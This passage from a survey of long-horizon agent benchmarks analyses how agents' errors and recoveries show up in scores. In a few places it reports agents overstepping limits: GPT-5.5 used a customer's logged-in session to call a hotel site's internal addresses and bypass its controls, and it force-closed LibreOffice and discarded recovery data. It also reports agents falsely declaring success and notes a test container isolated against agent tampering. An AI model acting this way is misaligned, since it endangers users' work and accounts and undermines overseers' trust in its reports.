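| Claude Opus 5 (lower entry) | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 (higher entry) | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |

The highest strict score is therefore 44.3%, about twice the launch figure. In late November 2026, Steel.dev listed no partial score above Claude Fable 5.1's 77.9%, but it did not yet include any models released that month.

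Some of this rise may come from changes to the benchmark. According to Steel.dev, a new release in August changed the tasks and grading, and Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its maximum effort setting, with strict scores 13 percentage points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. Sai has a higher partial score than the lower-scoring Opus 5 entry but a lower strict score, so which ranks higher depends on whether partly finished work counts.

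The harness also affects results here. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a separate channel for shell commands and notes that most of the official baselines lack one. Yuan and colleagues tested a smaller change, which let Claude Opus 4.7 make several tool calls before it looked at the screen again. It averaged 597 calls in 161 steps, or nearly four calls per look. This gives an agent fewer chances to catch a wrong click before acting on it, yet the strict score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. Perhaps fitting more work into its 500 steps helped the agent more than checking less often hurt it.

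### What changes during a run

Ten of the 108 tasks are labeled "dynamic environment". In these tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent works and change what it is supposed to do.

In one of these tasks, the agent fills in a purchase order form for an accountant, following rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. During the run, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later she raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. After these changes, some decisions that were correct when the agent made them are wrong.

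As with the Lua upgrades, the requirements have changed but the environment still works the same way, so the agent can fill in cells and save the form as before. A message announces each change, and the agent has to read it and work out which entries the change affects.

Six tasks carry the label "streaming interaction", which means that the screen can change between the screenshot and the agent's action. In a hotel booking task, an advertisement drifts around the screen. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button moves before the agent clicks. The click misses because the screenshot is out of date, and another click based on a new screenshot is likely to miss for the same reason.

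A task can carry both labels, so at most 16 tasks change in one or both ways. None of OSWorld 2.0's ten categories of difficulty covers a change in mechanics, and no task that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail contains one. The changes are to the content of messages, the requirements that follow from them and the position of things on the screen.

Yuan and colleagues list changing requirements among the things agents handle worst, but their scores give this only modest support. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed three of the ten dynamic tasks, a higher rate than on the whole benchmark, though their partial scores were slightly below average. Ten tasks are too few to show whether the claim is right.

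An agent can also pass a task without itself reacting to changes on the screen. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over moving obstacles, by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

The purchase order runs are more informative than the scores because they show that the agents failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but did not notice an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row, an error that had little to do with the changing rules. A low score on a dynamic task therefore does not always mean that the agent failed to adapt.

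### How agents dealt with their own mistakes

Yuan and colleagues also examined how five models spent their steps. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's steps. This could mean that the agents rarely noticed their mistakes, or that they fixed them quickly.

Other labels support the first explanation. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 90 of its 108 runs, while the step or time limit seriously held it back in only one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 86 and 26. So most runs ended with mistakes or unfinished work that the agent could still have tried to fix. But GPT-5.5 assigned these labels from reports that included the grader's feedback, and people then checked the labels. Hindsight may therefore have inflated the counts, as it may have in SWE-Marathon.

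When agents did notice an obstacle, they sometimes got around it in ways a user might not want. In the hotel booking task, GPT-5.5 struggled with the drifting advertisement and with buttons that did not respond. It then searched the website's code, found addresses that the site uses internally and called them directly. It reached the checkout page with the right room and received full marks. In one sense it recovered well, but Yuan and colleagues treat the run as a safety problem because the agent used the customer's logged-in session to bypass the site's normal controls.

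In another task, GPT-5.5 had to put a spinning logo into a LibreOffice presentation. When its attempts to control LibreOffice became unreliable, it force-closed the program five times, using a command that would also have closed any other LibreOffice documents the user had open. When LibreOffice offered to recover the document, the agent discarded the recovery data and confirmed that choice at a second prompt. It still scored 0.75. OSWorld 2.0 includes eight checks for harmful side effects, such as damaged documents and leaked passwords, but it reports them separately, so a repair can put a user's other work at risk without lowering the agent's score.

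## How terminal benchmarks test long command-line tasks

An agent on the command line operates a computer by typing commands and reading the text they print. Terminal-Bench, a project led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests agents on command-line tasks from many fields, including data analysis, network configuration, games and cybersecurity. Nearly all the agent's feedback is text, as in SWE-bench, but the task may be to compile an operating system or fit a curve to laboratory measurements.

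### One task from instruction to tests

A Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container with the files and programs the agent needs, a solution, and a set of tests. The solution, which the agent never sees, shows that the task is possible. When the agent stops, the tests check the final state of the container. Terminal-Bench's harness, Terminus, gives the model only a terminal window, which the model controls by sending keystrokes.

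Terminal-Bench's launch announcement describes a task in which the agent has to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of the light that a sample scatters at different wavelengths. Scientists usually give these peaks' positions in wavenumbers (waves per centimetre), but the file in the container lists wavelengths in nanometres.

If an agent writes a Python script that uses a curve-fitting library the container lacks, running the script produces a signalled error. Python stops and prints the name of the missing library, so the agent can install it with its next command.

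In the run described in the announcement, the agent looked for the peaks at the positions they would have in wavenumbers. A fitting program adjusts a curve to match the data as closely as possible, and it may return a result even where there is no peak. The command succeeded, but the results included negative peak heights and extremely large widths. The agent wrote that it was checking whether the numbers made sense, and accepted them.

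No error message appeared, but the output included a negative height. An agent that recognised this as impossible could have looked at the data file, noticed the units, converted them and rerun the fit in only a few commands.

In another run, the agent failed to work around an obvious problem. Terminus, running GPT-4.1, had to build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) from source code. It chose to install nano, a text editor that fills the terminal window and responds to key combinations. It could not operate nano and gave up instead of starting again with a different tool.

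A third task gives the agent an encryption program written for the benchmark, so the agent cannot know its commands from training. The agent solved the task by reading the program's help text. The program's behavior is documented and doesn't change, and the agent has no earlier belief about it to give up.

### What an agent can undo

As in OSWorld, every run starts from a fresh copy of the environment, and the agent cannot return to that starting state later. (Recovery-Bench, a separate test, instead starts agents in the middle of failed Terminal-Bench runs.)

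Whether the agent can undo an action therefore depends on what it has kept. It can reverse an edit if it copied the file first or the project uses version control. It can uninstall a package or restart a program it has stopped, though the program may have lost whatever it held in memory. If it deletes a compiled program, it can recompile the source code.

Input data are harder to replace. If the agent in the Raman task overwrites the spectrum with values converted with the wrong formula, it may be able to calculate the original values from the new ones. If it also deletes rows that look like noise, it can't recover those measurements unless it made a copy first.

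### From the first release to version 4.0

The release dates and task counts below come from a list by Snorkel AI, one of Terminal-Bench's sponsors. The scores for versions 1.0 and 3.0 come from the project's own announcements. The scores for 2.1 come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and those for 4.0 from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score |
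|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2%, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | below 50% (design target) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol (at launch) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 67.2%, Kimi K3.1 Pro (late November 2026) |

Version 2.0 dropped the easiest tasks, tightened the instructions and removed tasks that did not run reliably. One of the unreliable tasks, downloading a YouTube video, depended on the site's changing defences against bots, according to Snorkel AI. The paper on version 2.0 followed in January 2026 and classifies agents' errors.

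In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In nine tasks, something outside the container had changed after the tasks were released. The containers did not change, but agents had internet access and relied on software that other people maintain. Eight tasks allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests were written for the dialect of another system, Spark.

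Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that the corrections raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents and hardly changed their ranking. Some failures on version 2.0 were therefore not the agents' fault. The nine tasks with outside changes had exposed agents to real faults, but nobody had designed them to test recovery, so another route to the goal might not have existed.

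All the tasks in version 3.0 are new. Agents may have to produce an engineering drawing, a formal proof or a musical score, and in some tasks they work across several connected containers. At launch, Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. The harness shows the agent how much time it has, so the agent can plan for repairs.

For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench moved its tests to a separate container, mainly to stop agents from tampering with them. When a run ends, the harness copies the files the agent had to produce into this container and tests them there. As a side effect, the tests cannot detect damage to anything else in the agent's container.

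Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, corrected 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Two of the removed tasks were dropped because the newest models from every company solved them in all five attempts. Leading models now hardly ever run out of time, so agents that fail a task on version 4.0 have seldom been cut off while still repairing something.

The new limit also makes scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 hard to compare. The rise from 34% to 67% probably comes partly from better models and partly from longer runs and corrected tasks. The first digit of the version number now changes when old runs are no longer valid, and the second when only the grading has changed. Version 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks with updated tests.

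Terminal-Bench-Science applies the format to research. Its first release has 70 tasks, selected from 920 proposals by working scientists. Claude Opus 5 had the best score at launch, 30.0%. Tasks such as calibrating a sensor or reconstructing an image can give plausible but wrong results, so they may well produce more latent errors of the kind in the Raman task.

### Partial credit on longer tasks

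Terminal-Bench grades each task as passed or failed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate project by researchers at Tencent and several universities, keeps Terminal-Bench's format but gives credit for unfinished work. It has 46 tasks with a limit of 90 minutes each. In one, the agent repairs a program that finds extreme weather in climate data, and in another it plays Super Mario Bros. through typed commands. In the results as revised in October 2026, 17 models averaged 239 rounds and 88.9 minutes per run.

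For many tasks, Li and colleagues built a working project and then broke it. One such project extracts tables from scanned documents. As in SWE-Marathon, the agent can run visible checks, but most of the credit depends on hidden ones. The visible checks cover only the file format and a few simple examples, while the hidden checks may include renamed fields, missing values or rotated images.

At the end of the run, the grader gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1. With wₖ as the weight of the subtask, the reward for the whole task is:

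R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Some subtasks are scored all-or-nothing, such as getting a service to respond on the right port. Others are graded by degree, such as by the share of hidden cases with correct output. Suppose the file format has weight 1 and the hidden cases have weight 4. A program that uses the right format and handles three quarters of the hidden cases scores (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5 = 0.8. A pass requires at least 0.95, or 1.0 under a stricter standard, so this program does not pass.

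Grok 4.5 did best, passing 28.3% of tasks at 0.95 and 19.6% at 1.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 followed with 15.2% each at 0.95. Across all models, 50 of 782 runs passed (6.4%).

The other 732 runs would all get the same grade under pass-or-fail scoring. With partial credit, 241 of them earned rewards below 0.05, while 90 earned between 0.75 and 0.95. For example, Kimi K2.6 passed no task, but it earned 0.94 on one and came close on several others.

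Li and colleagues also classified 660 of the failed runs by how they ended. In 518 (79%), the agent was still working when time ran out. Few of these agents can have been close to finishing, because their average reward was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out many correct steps in a row but can't turn them into a finished result in time.

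Like the partial scores in OSWorld 2.0, though, the final reward does not show how the agent reached it. An agent that ends with 0.3 may have made slow, steady progress, spent eighty minutes stuck on one bug, or reached 0.6 and then broken something that worked. More time would mainly help an agent that was still making progress. A score of 0.3 also does not represent a fixed amount of work, since it depends on how the designers divided and weighted the task.

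In another 124 runs, the agent stopped before the limit. Fourteen of these had a reward of at least 0.75, which Li and colleagues call false finishes. On one legal task, seven different models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They had time for repairs but apparently did not detect any errors. Kimi K2.6's early stops had an average reward of only 0.11, so these look more like abandoned attempts.

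### Grading during the run

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by running the grader every 30 minutes. This new version has 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of the tasks at a threshold of 0.95 and 42.9% at 1.0. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, with 41.6% at 0.95.

Across 693 runs, the average reward rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. In 267 of these runs, the reward rose by more than 0.05 after the first half hour. In the other 426, it rose by less than that or fell, although some of those agents had little room to improve. A final grade alone would not distinguish the runs that made slow progress from those that stalled.

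Losing finished work was less common. In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 below the reward at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were games or puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position and may be impossible to undo. In some runs, agents overwrote useful output.

The checkpoints are too far apart to show most recoveries. If an agent deletes a file at minute 35 and restores it at minute 50, the grader records nothing unusual at minute 60. An agent whose reward rises may therefore have repaired many mistakes or none.

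Another change in version 2.0 is that the harness runs the tests when an agent declares that it has finished, and the agent has to continue if they fail. The agent therefore learns that something is wrong but not what. GPT-6 Astra first declared success after a median of 7 minutes. In the runs they never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared success 24 times on average and MiniMax M3 58 times. Across all the models, 92% of success declarations came from runs that never passed. Many agents evidently could not find the fault even after repeated rejections, much like the agents in StaminaBench that learned only that a test had failed.

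These rejections, together with the longer limit and corrected tasks, probably helped some agents. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 in version 2.0, which included the 46 original tasks and one new one. Because these changes were made together, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the chance to continue after a false finish.

Late repairs are also expensive. Each call to the model includes the history of the run so far, so later steps cost more. The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the solved tasks.

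The recorded commands show that runs in which an agent repeated the same command many times tended to score lower, and runs with more editing tended to score higher. But among the 800 runs that failed after using all three hours, these measures did not reliably show which agents had made more progress. Li and colleagues think the main difficulty is sustained debugging, because half of the 24 tasks that no model solved require the agent to find and repair defects in an existing program. However, the designers planted those defects, so the agent still starts these runs with no mistakes of its own.

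Thirty of the new tasks come closer to testing whether agents revise their beliefs. The agent sees how an existing program behaves in six scenarios and has to write a program that behaves the same way in three hidden ones. In one task, the agent uses records of past requests to work out how the web server nginx chooses between overlapping rules. A wrong guess will often conflict with one of the six visible scenarios, so the agent can check its guesses against them.

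GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30, which suggests that it can correct wrong guesses of this kind when it has examples to test them on. It may also have known much of the answer already, because nginx is widely used and well documented. The rules it had to discover were those of the program it was imitating, while its own commands worked as usual throughout.

### Test feedback compared with human guidance

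*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests what help an agent needs after it fails. Its 20 programming tasks come from university courses and from research and engineering work. The researchers estimate that an expert would need more than 1,000 minutes for each, compared with about 207 minutes for a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. As in SWE-bench, one set of tests checks the new work and another checks that existing features still function. Each set also gives a score for the share of steps completed.

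The best agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, passed 16.7% of the tasks. All the models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The agents also broke existing features in 12–30% of their runs. The damage was usually small, as they still completed more than 98% of the steps in those tests on average.

Feng and colleagues state that most tasks stall before they are 30% complete, and infer that agents fail early. Stalling before that point was the most common outcome for the commercial agents, but only one of the six did so in more than half of its runs. A low score also doesn't prove that the agent went wrong early. If the later steps depend on the first, one defect in the first step can make all of them fail, even if the agent introduced it an hour into the work.

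Feng and colleagues then gave two of the agents different kinds of help. In one condition, which they call self-correction, the agent received the test results after each attempt and could revise its work twice. In the others, people gave the agent a plan at the start, answered up to three requests for advice, or did both. These helpers explained the next steps but wrote no code. The table gives the share of tasks passed.

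| Condition | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results after each attempt | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human advice on request | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Human plan and advice | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Self-correction using only test results raised the pass rate by 25 points for Codex and 38 points for Claude Code. The best form of human help added another 10 and 7 points, respectively. These figures do not support Feng and colleagues' description of the gains from self-correction as marginal and those from human help as significantly higher. With only 20 tasks, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

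The term "self-correction" also overstates what the agents did, because the benchmark's own tests found the errors. In normal use, an agent would have to write such tests or notice the errors some other way. The large gain suggests that these agents can fix many of their mistakes once something reveals them, as in StaminaBench. The human plan worked about as well and took much less time (15 minutes per task instead of 44 for Claude Code), probably because it prevented some of the mistakes.

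Repairs could also break existing features. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the tests of existing features in 95% of tasks after its first revision, but in 90% after its second.

Feng and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs and found that simple coding mistakes were rarely the cause. Often an agent made a superficial change, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until it reached its step limit. In other runs, the environment caused the error but the agent attributed it to its own code, so its edits didn't fix the problem.

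## Why a success rate cannot separate avoiding errors from recovering from them

SWE-bench, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench all report the share of tasks an agent completes. An agent can reach the same share by making few mistakes or by repairing most of the mistakes it makes.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose a task has n steps. At each step the agent makes a mistake with probability e, and it repairs a share r of its mistakes before it goes on. A single unrepaired mistake makes the run fail. The chance of an unrepaired mistake at any one step is e(1 − r), so:

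success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Suppose a repairing agent makes a mistake at 5% of its steps and repairs 80% of those mistakes, while a careful agent makes a mistake at only 1% of its steps but never repairs one. For both, the rate of unrepaired mistakes per step, e(1 − r), is 0.01.

| | Repairing agent (e = 0.05, r = 0.8) | Careful agent (e = 0.01, r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes in 50 steps | 2.5 | 0.5 |
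| Success over 50 steps | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Success over 300 steps | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Success over 50 steps with a mistake at step 1 | 48.9% | 0% |

Since e and r affect success only through the product e(1 − r), neither more runs nor longer tasks would distinguish the agents. Their success rates differ only when a mistake is certain to have occurred. If an experimenter plants one at the first step, the repairing agent has an 80% chance of fixing it and a 61% chance of completing the other 49 steps, so it succeeds about 49% of the time. The careful agent always fails. A user would also see a difference after giving each agent a half-finished project with a bug in it.

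Real models also reach higher scores both by avoiding errors and by recovering from them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary ones on question-answering tests. On MathVista and MMMU, two tests that include images, the thinking models did better because their reasoning failed less often (32–45% of the time, compared with 53–55%), while recovery rates were similar. On some other tests, such as VisualPuzzles, they recovered from failures two to three times as often as the ordinary models.

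The formula assumes that the agent repairs mistakes immediately and that all steps are equally difficult and independent. If these assumptions don't hold for real agents, their success rates might provide some information about recovery after all.

Suppose the repairing agent no longer fixes mistakes immediately, but needs ten more steps to notice and fix each one. Mistakes in its last ten steps then stay in the result, and its success rate over 50 steps falls to 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is below the careful agent's. But a careful agent whose tasks end with ten especially hard steps could also score 40%, so you still couldn't tell from the score which kind of agent produced it.

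### Time horizons and constant failure rates

METR has collected the best-known data on how success falls with task length. It summarises each model by its 50% *time horizon*, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR usually had about four software engineers attempt each of its 228 tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

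Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. With h as the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord thought such a curve would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks and an agent that failed any one of them failed the whole task. He took this as indirect evidence that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

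The model above does not support that inference. Both of its agents have a constant failure rate and a half-life of 69 steps, yet one repairs 80% of its mistakes. A constant failure rate requires only that *unrepaired* mistakes occur steadily.

The rate may not be constant anyway. Ord's formula implies that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now preferred a curve with an extra parameter k:

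S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. These values could mean that agents often get past early difficulties and that humans are better at it, but they do not establish either claim.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent's chance of an unrepaired mistake is 0.1% per step on half of all tasks and 5% per step on the other half. It completes 51% of 50-step tasks. If the rate were the same on all tasks, it would then complete about 26% of 100-step tasks. Instead it completes 46%, because it already failed most of the hard tasks at 50 steps and still succeeds on most of the easy ones at 100. The average failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned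 this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general result. METR fits its data with a logistic curve. If the 80% horizon on such a curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from a failure rate that falls during a task, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind would not show which of the three is true.

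Equal difficulty is also doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. The model Qwen3-8B received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. The 48-step tasks began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step tasks. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

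Further experiments showed that most of this difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and about half of it came from the lists. Agents may therefore do worse on long tasks partly because each step is harder, rather than because they have more mistakes to recover from. However, Zhao's tasks were pure arithmetic, and nobody has shown that the early steps of METR's longer tasks are harder in the same way.

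### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Steps are not independent if one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of several common words. Each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

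Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 did well with a long, error-free history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

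Self-conditioning might help distinguish the two agents in the model. The repairing agent makes five times as many mistakes, and a repaired mistake usually stays in the trajectory. If repaired mistakes have the same effect as unrepaired ones, which the experiment did not test, this agent's error rate would rise faster and its success rate would fall more steeply on long tasks. But a steeper fall could also come from weaker recovery. The chance of an unrepaired mistake per step rises from 1% to 2% if the error rate e doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 while the repair rate r stays at 0.8, or if e stays at 0.05 and r drops to 0.6.

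Qwen3 thinking models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The result shows that they avoid new mistakes, but not that they repair old ones, because adding correctly to a wrong total still gives a wrong total. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total in every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but filled up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

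Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks, searching for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. Roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) fit this pattern. These shares are only rough estimates of self-conditioning, since an agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea.

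Later work supports the basic finding and adds some detail:

- *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 10–42% when the conversation contained one earlier mistake and by 24–62% when it contained five. Models often gave the same wrong answer again.
- *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models can become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Quoting the failed call in the error message roughly doubled the likelihood of repetition, while rewording the message made almost no difference. So even a signalled error can be hard for a weak agent to get past.
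- *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a model that had to keep a count. Once the count in its history was wrong, it stayed wrong until an outside message gave the true value. A single message did not reliably keep the count right, but the experiment found no counting errors when the true value came before every new item.

### A large comparison of short and long tasks

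*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured how success changes with task length across 23,392 runs. Ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three runs per task in each of two harnesses. In the simpler harness, the models completed 76.3% of tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes. The rate was 59.8% for tasks of 5–30 minutes, 50.5% for 30–120 minutes and 52.1% for longer tasks.

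The design makes this decline hard to interpret. The human times are estimates, and Khanal and colleagues checked only a sample of them against their own times. They are also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task rated at 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 tool calls, while a software task with the same rating needs 15–25. Average partial credit on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, but on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

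The harness also limits recovery. It stops a run if the agent makes the same call three times within six steps, or if the run exceeds 120,000 input tokens. An agent that would have changed its approach after the third failure is stopped before it can. Runs also have a step limit, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent mistakes would predict, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so if its mistakes were independent it should pass 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones, but it passed 22.2%. They give a similar example for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, which they treat as twice as long as short ones. However, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. The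 multiples of two and four are also assumed rather than measured.

They also report that agents more often fail to complete even the first subtask when a task is long. GLM-4.5 Air did not complete it in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. This could mean that early mistakes persist, but the first subtask of a long task may also be harder.

Khanal and colleagues divide the variance in success across tasks in the two longer groups by the variance in the two shorter ones. This ratio is about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four best models and at most 1.26 for the rest, and they regard a high value as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, and those two rates alone give its reported ratio of 1.26. The measure therefore adds little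 to the success rates.

The last measure is meant to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops acting coherently. It uses entropy, which is higher when the agent's calls are spread more evenly over different tools. A meltdown begins when the entropy of the last five calls rises above 1.711 bits. DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these were two of the best models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

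A simpler explanation is that the measure may count some recoveries as meltdowns. The entropy of five calls can exceed 1.711 bits only if they involve at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test has used four tools, and this is a sensible way to track down a mistake. An agent that keeps calling a single tool has an entropy of zero, so the measure may also miss the repetitive loops found on other benchmarks.

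### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task gives two further measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

At 50 steps, both agents in the model have a 60.5% chance of success (p = 0.605). With four attempts, each has a 97.6% chance of succeeding at least once and a 13.4% chance of succeeding every time. A third agent that always solves the same 60.5% of tasks and never solves the others would score 60.5% on both measures. Repeated runs can therefore show whether failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated in some.

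In practice, failures are partly concentrated in particular tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed eight times in a row on about 2% of them, but it did so on 25%. Zhao cites similar figures from METR's data, in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

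Zhao also uses repeated runs to study how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a comparable two-hour task once. In general, if m₂(t) is the chance that two runs of length t both succeed:

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

In this formula k describes the failure rate within a task, so mixing easy and hard tasks no longer distorts it. The horizon at which four runs all succeed is shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), which would be four if the failure rate were constant. In METR's data the factor is only about 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 and a failure rate that rises during a task. But this holds only if the early steps of long tasks are as easy as the same steps in short tasks, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment shows that they may not be.

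None of these measures isolates recovery. Each attempt starts clean, so mistakes don't carry over from one attempt to the next. A high pass@k means that an agent would eventually succeed if someone could recognise its failures and reset the environment after each one. This helps the careful agent as much as the repairing agent, although the careful agent never fixes anything. A high pass^k means that the agent is consistent, either because it avoids mistakes or because it reliably repairs them. Even an exact value of k would describe only how often unrepaired mistakes occur at different points in a task. To estimate e and r separately, researchers also have to count repaired mistakes, which usually leave no trace in the final grade.

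## Errors and recoveries counted in recorded runs

Repaired mistakes usually remain visible in the trajectory, so researchers who read it step by step can estimate an agent's error rate e and its repair rate r. The published share of errors recovered ranges from 95% to none, and much of the spread arises because researchers count different things.

### How researchers label a run

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to a change, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Looking in the wrong folder does not count, and neither does a reasonable guess that turns out badly.

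Next, researchers look for the step where the trouble began. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from the failed test, find the step that produced the failure, and then find the earlier decision that led to it. They repeat this until they reach a step with no error before it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, do the same with screenshots from OSWorld and skip steps that only inherit an earlier mistake. If the company's page is missing from the web server, an annotator would trace the failure back past the firewall commands to the edit of the backup file.

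Finally, they decide whether the agent recovered. *ReTerm* (2026) requires the trajectory to contain the error, the correction and later evidence that the correction worked. Neither the agent's own claim nor passing the task is enough. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake and still solves the task. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) separates returning to a valid action from then making progress on the task, and finds that the rates of the two change on different scales.

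These choices can change the result completely. Suppose an agent makes four mistakes on the web server task:

- It mistypes a path, sees the error message and corrects it.
- It edits a backup of the settings file, although the file's name ends in "old", and finds the right file thirty commands later.
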